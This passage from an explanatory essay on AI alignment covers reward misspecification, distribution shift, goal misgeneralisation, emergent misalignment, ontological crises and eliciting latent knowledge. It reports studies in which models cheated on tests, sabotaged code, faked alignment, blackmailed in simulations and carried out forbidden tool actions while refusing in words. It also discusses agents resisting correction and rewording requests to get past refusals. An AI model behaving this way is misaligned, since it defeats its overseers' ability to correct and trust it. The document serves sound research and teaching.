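The average error is 0.001 × 1.0, or 0.001, which would look excellent in any test on held-out data. But the agent picks the bad plan every time, so its regret is 0.8, or 800 times the average error.

Optimisation raised the bad plan's share from 0.1% to 100%. In general, if a policy makes no plan more than C times as common as it was in the training data, its average error in use is at most C times the training error. Here C is 1,000, so with a training error of 0.001, the average error in use can be as high as 1.0. The developers can't know C in advance, because it depends on what the agent ends up choosing. This is a Goodhart effect, but the score fails because of one rare mistake rather than an omission from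 the objective.

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that if the training data cover everything the agent could do, a low enough error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, however low, some plausible training distributions still allow high regret.

The two results are compatible because "low enough" depends on how rare the worst mistake is. In the hospital, an average error below 0.0008 would have kept the bad plan's score below 0.8. If the plan had made up one in a million training examples, the limit would have been 0.0000008. Nobody can set a safe level of error without knowing how rare the plans an optimiser might find are in the training data.

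Still, if a network's mistakes are small and scattered, the highest-scoring plan may be a very good one.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to train on more varied data. For an input shift, developers can also give more weight to training examples of kinds that will be more common in use. If paintings make up 1% of training images and 50% of images in use, each painting should get a weight of 50 and each photograph a weight of about 0.5. Reweighting can't help if the training data contain no paintings.

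In the hospital, the best addition to the training data would be the plans the agent itself selects. If the pharmacists examined its chosen plan carefully, they would score it zero, and the retrained network would rank it last. Repeating this process catches mistakes one after another, but only if people can recognise a bad plan and nobody carries out an irreversible one first.

*Adversarial training* speeds up the loop by using a second program to search for inputs that make the model fail, then adding them to the training data. KataGo's developers tried this with their Go program, but new adversaries still beat it. This may be partly because each model has its own weak points. For a simple type of network, D'Amour and colleagues calculated that a small shift aimed at one copy can triple its error while barely affecting another equally accurate copy. Retraining may therefore remove the weaknesses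 the search found and leave different ones.

Developers can also penalise an agent for leaving familiar ground. In training language models, they commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and a trusted earlier one. If the trusted policy picks each plan as often as it occurs in the training data, the best policy under the penalty picks it with a probability proportional to

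(share in the training data) × exp(score/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. In the hospital example, this gives:

| Penalty β | Chance of best plan | Chance of bad plan | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 11% | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 81% | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

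A strong penalty prevents disaster, but it also prevents nearly all the improvement. The true value never rises much above 0.51, although a plan worth 0.8 is available, because the best plan is almost as unfamiliar as the bad one. Weakening the penalty raises the learned score at every step, so developers can't use the score to decide when to stop. Fluri and colleagues proved that high regret remains possible under penalties of this kind too. In practice, developers can do better by rating samples of what the agent does at each penalty strength.

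Another approach is to have the system recognise unfamiliar inputs and hand them to a person. Recognising them is called *out-of-distribution detection*, and it is difficult because the training data contain no examples of what the detector has to find. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that detection can be unlearnable even when the two kinds of input don't overlap. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one method to work everywhere.

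Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) explain in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that any finite set of examples leaves gaps, any of which could contain unfamiliar inputs. More examples shrink the gaps without closing them, and even a learner that can collect data indefinitely can't always learn to detect unfamiliar inputs.

The problem is solvable if every unfamiliar input is at least a known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. As examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is also learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the probabilities of each vary smoothly enough. In both cases, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need, but only if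 the familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size.

These conditions may explain why detectors do reasonably well on standard tests, where the unfamiliar images often look quite different from the familiar ones. A hospital can't count on unfamiliar cases looking different. When the regulator halves a dose, the patient records look the same as before, so a detector that examines only the records will miss the change. It would also have failed to flag the bad ordering plan, because that plan was in the training data.

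Disagreement between several copies of a model is another warning sign, and one that makes use of underspecification. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 25% of pictures from a standard image collection and 51% of pictures from a collection with unusual settings and viewpoints, counting only the kinds of object found in both. But copies that all relied on surgical ink would agree with one another and give no warning.

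### From conversation to action

Distribution shift also affects safety training. Developers have mostly taught language models to refuse harmful requests in conversation. Many of these models now work as agents that browse the web, edit files and run programs. Their inputs include web pages and the results of their own earlier actions, and they can do harm by acting rather than by answering. The rules "don't help to cause harm" and "decline when someone in a chat asks for something harmful" fit conversational training equally well, so developers can't use conversational tests to tell which rule a model learned.

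*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025) tested models on 100 harmful tasks, both as chatbots and as agents controlling a web browser. Models that refused such requests as chatbots often attempted them as agents. After people reworded the requests to get around refusals, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. These figures reflect the deliberate rewording as well as the change in setting, and both models are old by 2026 standards.

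Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to a controlled test in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users. After ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

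This is strong evidence that safety training can work in conversation but fail in other settings for the same model. We can't use it to estimate how often that happens in released models, because the team deliberately set up the cheating. More varied safety training was one of the measures that worked, which suggests that the problem came largely from training on too narrow a range of situations.

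*Mind the GAP* (2026) found cases in all six models it tested where the model refused a request in words while carrying out the forbidden action with a tool. Anyone who read only the reply would have recorded a refusal. Safety training does carry over to some extent, since agents still refuse some tasks, but developers need to test actions separately from words.

### Whether robust reinforcement learning is the core of the problem

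*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, an essay on an internet forum, contends that a single obstacle lies behind the failure of many different proposals for alignment. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can write down exactly what it means for a machine to serve a particular person, so the machine has to learn it.
2. What machines learn is fragile under shift and attack. Developers normally cope by deploying a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it.
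3. Learning what a person wants takes interaction with the world, so a machine has to become competent before it can learn this properly.
4. A sufficiently competent agent can interfere with its own correction, and tends to do so.
5. So the normal way of repairing fragile learning breaks down just when mistakes become hardest to undo.

The essay supports the first premise with the example of defining the person in charge as whoever has access to a certain terminal. A capable machine could then seize the terminal and become its own principal. The essay supports the fifth premise with a result from reinforcement learning theory. An agent that is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy has to explore so widely that, in some environments, it will make a catastrophic mistake. People mostly avoid such mistakes because pain and disgust keep them away from many dangers. An AI system might have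 no comparable aversion to disabling the people who correct it.

The essay considers several possible solutions. Developers could build systems that only predict, but the essay says these would probably be much less useful. Developers could also read an agent's internal states and intervene when its plans look bad, but a misaligned agent that understood this would have a reason to make those states harder to read. Or they could reward good reasoning as well as good results, but an agent might then learn reasoning that only looks good while it exploits the score for results. The essay doesn't claim that any of these must fail, and it acknowledges that cautious agents that avoid unexplored actions could be safer.

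One reader replied that alignment has several core problems, not one. The example of the empty shelf supports this, because even if the ordering system had robustly learned what the hospital wanted, it would still have had no information about the nurse's telephone call.

The third premise also looks weaker than the others. Language models learned a lot about what people want by predicting text, before reinforcement learning made them capable agents. The essay distinguishes learning what someone wants from learning to care about it, and suggests that both may require competence first, though this is still a conjecture. If training can instil a reasonable concern for people's wishes while a system is still easy to correct, developers don't face the sequence the argument describes.

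The fourth premise depends on what an agent has access to as well as on how capable it is. An ordering system that forecasts demand very well still can't alter its own training if it has no access to the computers where that happens. Capability and access are harder to separate when the agent's job is to write and run software, because it may need some of the same access to do its work.

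## Learning the wrong goal from correct training

An agent with no access to its own training can still learn the wrong goal, even if the people who trained it scored everything correctly. The scores only determine which behaviour earns a reward during training, and two agents with different goals can behave identically until the situation changes.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that books flights. It learns from a customer's past choices, and assumes that she scores each flight as

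a × cost + b × stops + c × night,

where night is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight. The customer, Alice, has true weights of −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2. Suppose it later has to choose between two non-stop flights.

| Occasion | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
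| Training | Non-stop, night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Training | One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Training | One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Later | Non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Later | Non-stop, night, cost 8 | −11 | 10 |

In training, both sets of weights ranked the same flight first. It was the only non-stop flight, so Alice's dislike of stops was enough to explain her choice. The assistant later booked the expensive night flight when she would have much preferred the other one, even though all its training examples were correct.

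### Telling a wrong goal from a wrong score or a lack of skill

Shah and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model that did well in training is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal and not the intended one. They count a model as *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a new prompt or brief further training, would make it do the task well there.

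Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a more formal definition that covers only reinforcement learning. It requires a low reward in the new setting, together with

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

where τ is the path the system takes. The left side is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is its probability if the system follows a fixed rule that aims at nothing, averaged over many such rules. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system which kept walking to the goal's old location was an agent. For a system that wandered at random from unfamiliar starting points, the probability was 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

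A rougher test is whether the bad behaviour would get a high training score. If it would, the specification is at fault. If it would score poorly, the next thing to check is whether the system is still doing something competently. The last two rows of this table describe an existing agent that Shah and colleagues tested, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order.

| Behaviour | Score by the training reward | Still competent? | Fault |
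|---|---|---|---|
| A boat in CoastRunners circles for points | High | Yes | Misstated objective |
| The sphere agent gets stuck when its view is upside down | Low | No | Lack of skill |
| The sphere agent follows a misleading guide | Very negative | Yes | Mislearned goal |

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. The agent that got stuck earned roughly zero reward, while the one that followed a misleading guide kept collecting penalties.

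### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, and received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

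A success rate can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. But a crude program that just kept moving right, with some random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could easily come from being better at staying alive. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward, so it had probably been hitting coins by accident.

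The agent could also have been heading for the wall, because the coin always stood beside one in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so using it to infer where the agent was heading would have given the wrong answer.

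Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. To make this fix, the developers had to know that the coin's position needed to vary. That is easy to see in CoinRun, but it is hard to work out what needs to vary in a hospital. Sometimes nobody has even decided what the right answer is. In another of the team's experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of the runs where it had a free choice. Neither choice was wrong based on its training, because colour and shape had always appeared together.

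A shift that the agent itself causes can also expose a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, which it could destroy by picking up shields. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, didn't make this mistake.

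### Following an anti-expert

The sphere agent had to visit spheres in a simulated three-dimensional world, in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It received a reward for visiting the right sphere next and a penalty for visiting a wrong one, and it could observe its rewards. In training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order and continue alone.

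The researchers then replaced the expert with an *anti-expert*, which visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022) that this failure arose unintentionally in an agent built for earlier research on learning from others.

It is not clear that this agent had a wrong goal. It may have been aiming to follow its partner, or it may have been aiming to visit the spheres in the right order and falsely believed that its partner knew the way. That belief would have been true throughout training. The penalties should have corrected it, but an agent that had always had a reliable guide may never have learned to treat penalties as evidence about the guide. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between these explanations,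 because it depends on behaviour and not on its cause.

An experiment could help to decide by making sure the agent knows the order before it meets the anti-expert. First, an expert shows it the order and leaves, and the agent completes a round alone. Then the anti-expert arrives, stays for a while and leaves. If the agent keeps to the right order throughout, the original failure came from relying on a bad guide for information it lacked. If it follows the anti-expert and then returns to the right order, it probably had the information and was aiming to follow. If it continues in the wrong order after the anti-expert leaves, the bad route has replaced what it knew, and the question stays open.

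The same doubt applies to the CoinRun agent, which might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward, then used their company's proprietary algorithm to work out what the original reward could have meant. The algorithm produced two candidates, reaching the right-hand side and getting the coin. An agent that pursued both got the coin in 65.42% of levels. Exploring the new levels couldn't show which candidate was correct, but once a person had picked it, the figure rose to 71.70%.

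### Whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thinks this pattern will become general and very dangerous. He expects a "sharp left turn", at which an AI system's skills suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, an AI system will start to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and biotechnology.
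2. Its skills will carry over, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, and the world exposes false predictions.
3. Nothing comparable corrects its goals. A system can pursue almost any goal skilfully, and a wrong goal doesn't lead to false predictions.
4. Greater skill also works against safeguards added in training. For example, a system can usually pursue its goal better if nobody switches it off.
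5. So after such a shift, the skills remain but the system no longer aims at what people want.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread our ancestors' genes, including the enjoyment of food and sex. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting the spread of their genes as their aim.

This is a single case, and natural selection couldn't anticipate the problem. Soares accepts that people can anticipate it and adjust training accordingly, but he doubts that current proposals are good enough. The first premise also matters, because if skills extend gradually, developers have a chance to see which goals fail to carry over while they can still correct the system.

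The second premise is too strong if it means that competence removes false beliefs in general. The taxi network and KataGo performed extremely well despite serious errors in their models, because ordinary use rarely exposed those errors. But the argument holds if the system is merely skilled enough to do damage, and a system with patchy knowledge could be that skilled.

Most of the argument's force comes from the third premise. As with the hospital's ordering system, data can show that a forecast is wrong but not that an aim is wrong, so only people can correct the aim. People do give feedback on aims, and the 2% of random coins shows that a little of the right kind can be enough. But they can give feedback only on behaviour they notice. Shah and colleagues point out that feedback also can't distinguish a system with the intended goal from one that has another goal and behaves well to avoid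 being penalised.

The fourth premise assumes that the safeguards are separate from the system's goal. If deferring to people were part of that goal, more skill could make the system better at deferring. Soares would reply that the third premise makes such a goal hard to instil.

Soares wrote in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, since understanding a goal doesn't make a system adopt it. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn. He admits that his view is inconveniently hard to test before it is too late.

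### The case that values are easier to learn than skills

Beren Millidge argues for the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). The case for it can be set out like this:

1. It is usually easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Most people can tell that a patient has recovered, but few could have treated the illness.
2. Human writing is full of judgements about what is good and bad, so a language model learns a great deal about values while it learns to predict text.
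3. Training favours simple explanations. One general disposition to be helpful and honest is simpler than a long list of situations in which to behave well.
4. So good values should extend to new situations at least as readily as skills do.

The first premise holds for many ordinary tasks but is doubtful for the work people most want from advanced AI. An engineer who couldn't design a safety-critical program may also be unable to see what is wrong with one. The second premise is well supported, but it concerns knowledge, and Soares already grants that capable systems will know what people want.

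The main disagreement is therefore over the third premise. The CoinRun results count against it, because the agents learned "go right" instead of "get the coin", and Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal. But those agents started training from scratch and had never encountered the idea that coins are valuable. A language model has already learned about many kinds of character from human writing, so training might easily select a general disposition. Experiments on language models suggest that it does, though the disposition isn't always a good one.

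### Narrow training that changes a model's character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model a little further. They used 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in unrelated ones, though it isn't goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, because the training examples were bad.

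Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These controls suggest that the model generalised from what the answers implied about whoever was giving them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers. A reward is a number and contains far less information than a written example of bad behavior. They take this result as a sign that the model already had a representation of a bad character, which training drew on.

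To look for one, they compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it improved the misaligned models' behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of such features throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

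Two 2026 papers question whether the effect is so orderly. *An Emergent Mirage* found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that the apparent cure depended largely on differences in the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, tested eight models on 13 sets of harmful training data under the same conditions. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in misalignment, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it. But models with similar overall scores misbehaved in quite different ways, which is hard to explain if the misbehavior comes from a single bad character. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because each explanation rests on different models and data.

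This evidence partly supports Millidge's side, since it shows that training can change a model's conduct across many subjects at once. Soares's third premise suggests that goals have no structure of this kind to settle into, which looks wrong for current language models. But the structure doesn't necessarily favour good conduct, since a few thousand bad answers were enough to override a great deal of safety training.

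### Good behaviour that depends on the prompt

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This strongly supports the optimists if it means good conduct is easy to restore, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it questions unrelated to code. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python text string.

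| Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |

Both models would have passed the ordinary test. The trigger can also be a topic. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest of which were safe. It then gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

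Dubiński and colleagues also tried a repair like Wang's, training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code. Misaligned answers almost disappeared under ordinary prompts but continued at a low rate, 0.41%, with the Python format. Overall, these results moderately favour Soares's side, because the models behaved better in situations people had tested than in ones they hadn't. But the triggers resembled the bad training data, so these experiments don't show that good conduct fails in new situations generally.

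### Cheating, and the instructions that accompany it

The Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues is closer to real training. Besides sabotaging code, the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks pretended to be aligned and reasoned about harmful goals. As with insecure code, the wider misalignment depended on the context. When the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the model still learned to cheat but mostly did not develop the wider misalignment.

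*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta. It used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more likely to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. Models given the extra line in their instructions also cheated, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

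The size of both effects is uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that cheating on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but didn't cause broad misalignment. Another replication in 2026, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

The technique may also leave some misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same instruction. When they later gave it that instruction again, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the false answers. The lower figure is probably more relevant to reinforcement learning, where the model also generates its own answers.

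The reframing result supports the view that people can steer how values generalise. The model performed the same acts for the same reward, and one sentence changed what else it learned from them. But developers can only write that sentence if they know about the cheating in advance, and Soares is worried about the failures they don't foresee.

### Teaching good conduct in advance

A more ambitious approach is to give a model beliefs or values that will protect it during later training, even if nobody is watching for a particular problem. Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 artificial documents that said cheating on tests was useful because it helped developers find flaws. The model appeared to accept the idea, since it spoke well of cheating, held to that view in debate, and approved of its own cheating when shown examples.

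Then they trained it on the flawed programming problems, without the extra line in the instructions. It became more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others (higher is worse). Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad character instead of breaking it as intended. When they used documents to create a new link between cheating and particular ethical views, later training did produce models with those views.

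They also describe two attempts from 2026. Khursheed and colleagues combined artificial documents with fine-tuning on conversations that followed written principles. The documents added no benefit, and models trained with them were more likely to misbehave in certain contexts than models trained on the conversations alone. Korbak and colleagues trained models on material about good AI behaviour before the final stages of training, but the effects often didn't survive those stages or carry over to more realistic tests.

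These results count against the expectation that the good values a model professes will hold up under further training. They are weaker evidence about what is possible, since Jose and Stastny tested one model from 2024 with a fairly small set of documents, and a leading developer could use far more. Their finding about interviews is harder to dismiss. The model gave the desired answers in every kind of questioning they tried, but those answers didn't predict what it would learn next.

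## When the concepts in a goal no longer fit the world

Asking a model about its values helps only if its words refer to the same things as the questioner's. Similarly, an agent's goal depends on its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. For example, an agent that aims to keep an antidote in stock needs some way of sorting states of the world into "in stock" and "not in stock". As the agent learns more, it may replace its ontology with a better one, which may contain nothing that matches the terms of the goal.

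### Carrying a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) calls this mismatch between a goal's concepts and the world an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and calculates that temperature from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, its goal no longer determines which states are good, and it can't plan until it has translated the goal into the new model's terms.

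The agent could avoid the problem by pursuing certain sensor readings, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for what people want the agent to achieve. He tries to translate the goal instead.

Suppose the old model gives each state o a value U(o). The translation needs a mapping φ, which assigns each new state s a set of probabilities over the old states. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it maps to:

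U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o), summed over the old states o.

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second mapping from old states to new ones and checks how well each model can simulate the other. The procedure translates a new state into old states, uses the old model to predict an action's effect, and translates the prediction back. It then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this prediction and the new model's own. It does the same in the opposite direction and for sensor readings, and picks the pair of mappings with the smallest total divergence.

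A small example shows where the choice is arbitrary. In the old model, a shelf is either low (worth 0) or stocked (worth 1). Ordering makes it stocked and dispensing makes it low. In the new model, the shelf can be empty, half full or full, and each action moves it one step. The agent has no sensor on the shelf. "Empty" clearly maps to "low" and "full" to "stocked", but "half full" is one step from both. Assigning it entirely to either old state gives a total divergence of 4.68. An even split gives 4.59, so the procedure uses the even split and values a half-full shelf at 0.5.

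This affects what the agent does. Suppose one supplier is certain to leave the shelf half full, while another has a 60% chance of filling it and a 40% chance of leaving it empty.

| "Half full" maps to | Value of half full | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | The risky supplier |
| An even split | 0.5 | The risky supplier |
| Stocked | 1 | The reliable supplier |

All three mappings are consistent with the old goal, which never covered half-full shelves. The hospital's preference depends on whether half a shelf is enough to treat the next patient, and neither model contains that information. The procedure gives 0.5 only because the two ends of the shelf are mirror images.

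De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. The best mapping matched the new right-hand end to the old one and split the new middle square almost evenly between two old squares (0.503 and 0.496). The split did no harm because both old squares were worth 0. But the search also settled on several worse mappings, depending on where it started. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

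### When features that went together come apart

Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers behind the 50,000-level CoinRun test, studies a related problem he calls *model splintering*. It happens when an agent moves to a more detailed model of the world and its goal can be extended in several reasonable but conflicting ways.

Suppose the ordering system's first model has a single feature for antidote vials, and its score counts them. A more detailed model records whether each vial has a blue cap, whether it arrived cold and whether it contains the drug. Every vial so far has had all three features. The system could now score each vial as

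a × blue + b × cold + c × drug, where a + b + c = 1,

and every vial on record would still score 1, whatever the weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a cold, blue-capped counterfeit scores 0.8. A genuine vial from a new supplier that uses red caps scores only 0.6.

Extra detail does no harm by itself, because if the three features always went together in use as well, every choice of weights would give the same result. Splintering differs from distribution shift, which can cause errors even if the system's model stays the same. Splintering concerns what happens to the goal when the model changes, although a shift often makes the different versions of the goal disagree.

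Armstrong suggests that an agent could watch for such disagreements, and act cautiously or ask a person when it finds one. But some rival version of the goal always disagrees. For example, "Count every vial except number 4,071" fits all records made before that vial arrived. Armstrong therefore compares only natural extensions of the goal, which roughly means simple ones, but he leaves open how to measure simplicity. Asking people may not help if their own concept has split. "Honour", for example, has split into several ideas, and people may not have decided which they value.

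### The diamond in the vault

De Blanc's procedure assumes that someone can list the states of both models. A neural network's internal states are unlabeled, so developers first have to find out what they represent. *Ontology identification* is the task of finding what in a model's representation corresponds to a human concept.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why training on human judgements may not achieve this. They imagine a vault built to protect a diamond. The vault has a camera and many mechanisms, which are too complicated for the owner to operate. A network called the predictor predicts what the camera will show if a given plan is carried out. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search picks the plan with the best predicted rating.

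Some plans make the video look good by tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake. To predict the video accurately in such cases, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, so it already contains the information the owner needs. The developers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer.

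At least two different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's internal representation of the diamond and bases its report on that. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

| Case | Truth | A person's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
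| Training: a clumsy theft | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Later: a theft with undetectable tampering | Stolen | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If every label is correct, an accurate translator and a perfect simulator of the people who labeled the data fit the training data equally well. If people mislabel 1% of the cases, the simulator fits better, because it agrees with every label while the translator agrees with only 99% of them.

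Christiano and colleagues propose a series of remedies and look for a case where each one fails. For example, a trusted person could tamper with the camera and then label the footage correctly, even though it would fool anyone else. But a reporter trained on these labels could learn to answer as a very well-informed person would, and still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands. Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while translating the predictor's knowledge into answers may get more complicated as the predictor grows, so with a large enough predictor the human simulator could be the simpler reporter.

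The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal from a later contest that uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ between the two. But a reporter might earn that reward by responding to some hidden difference other than whether the diamond is safe, so differing answers wouldn't prove that the reporter was telling the truth.

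Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they find a single plausible counterexample. Their results therefore show that these remedies aren't guaranteed to work, but leave open how often a real reporter would turn out to be a simulator. They think language models might work mostly with human concepts. They doubt that an AI system will replace our physics with a radically different one, though they find the idea useful for constructing examples. They worry more about a messy mismatch, in which parts of a model's computation have no short explanation in human terms.

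### Whether a fully automatic method is possible

An argument on an internet forum goes further and suggests that no automatic method could identify human concepts both safely and usefully. It has five steps:

1. A safe and useful method takes easy cases that people have labelled and produces a reporter. The reporter never wrongly answers "yes", and it correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.
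2. Developers can add the newly answered cases to the easy set and run the method again.
3. If the method keeps finding new cases, repeating it will eventually settle every case.
4. In very strange cases, the right answer depends on what people value.
5. The original labels recorded only plain facts, so they couldn't have supplied that information. Such a method is therefore impossible.

If a robotic surgeon turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, all its organs would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. A mirrored diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. A system can't determine whether it is safe to extend "healthy" or "diamond" to a mirrored object unless it has learned why people care about the object.

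The first step sets a standard that probably no learner can meet. If each round independently had a 99.9% chance of being free of mistakes, the chance of completing 1,000 rounds without a mistake would be only 37%. The learner would then treat any mistakes as correct labels in later rounds. So a method reliable enough to use once could still be useless for settling every case by repetition.

Even a method that never made mistakes might not settle every case. For example, a program that sorts essays by topic could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would handle new cases forever without learning to recognise a new topic. The argument's proponents assume that developers can always find a predictor that helps with something new, but acknowledge that they have no formal proof of impossibility.

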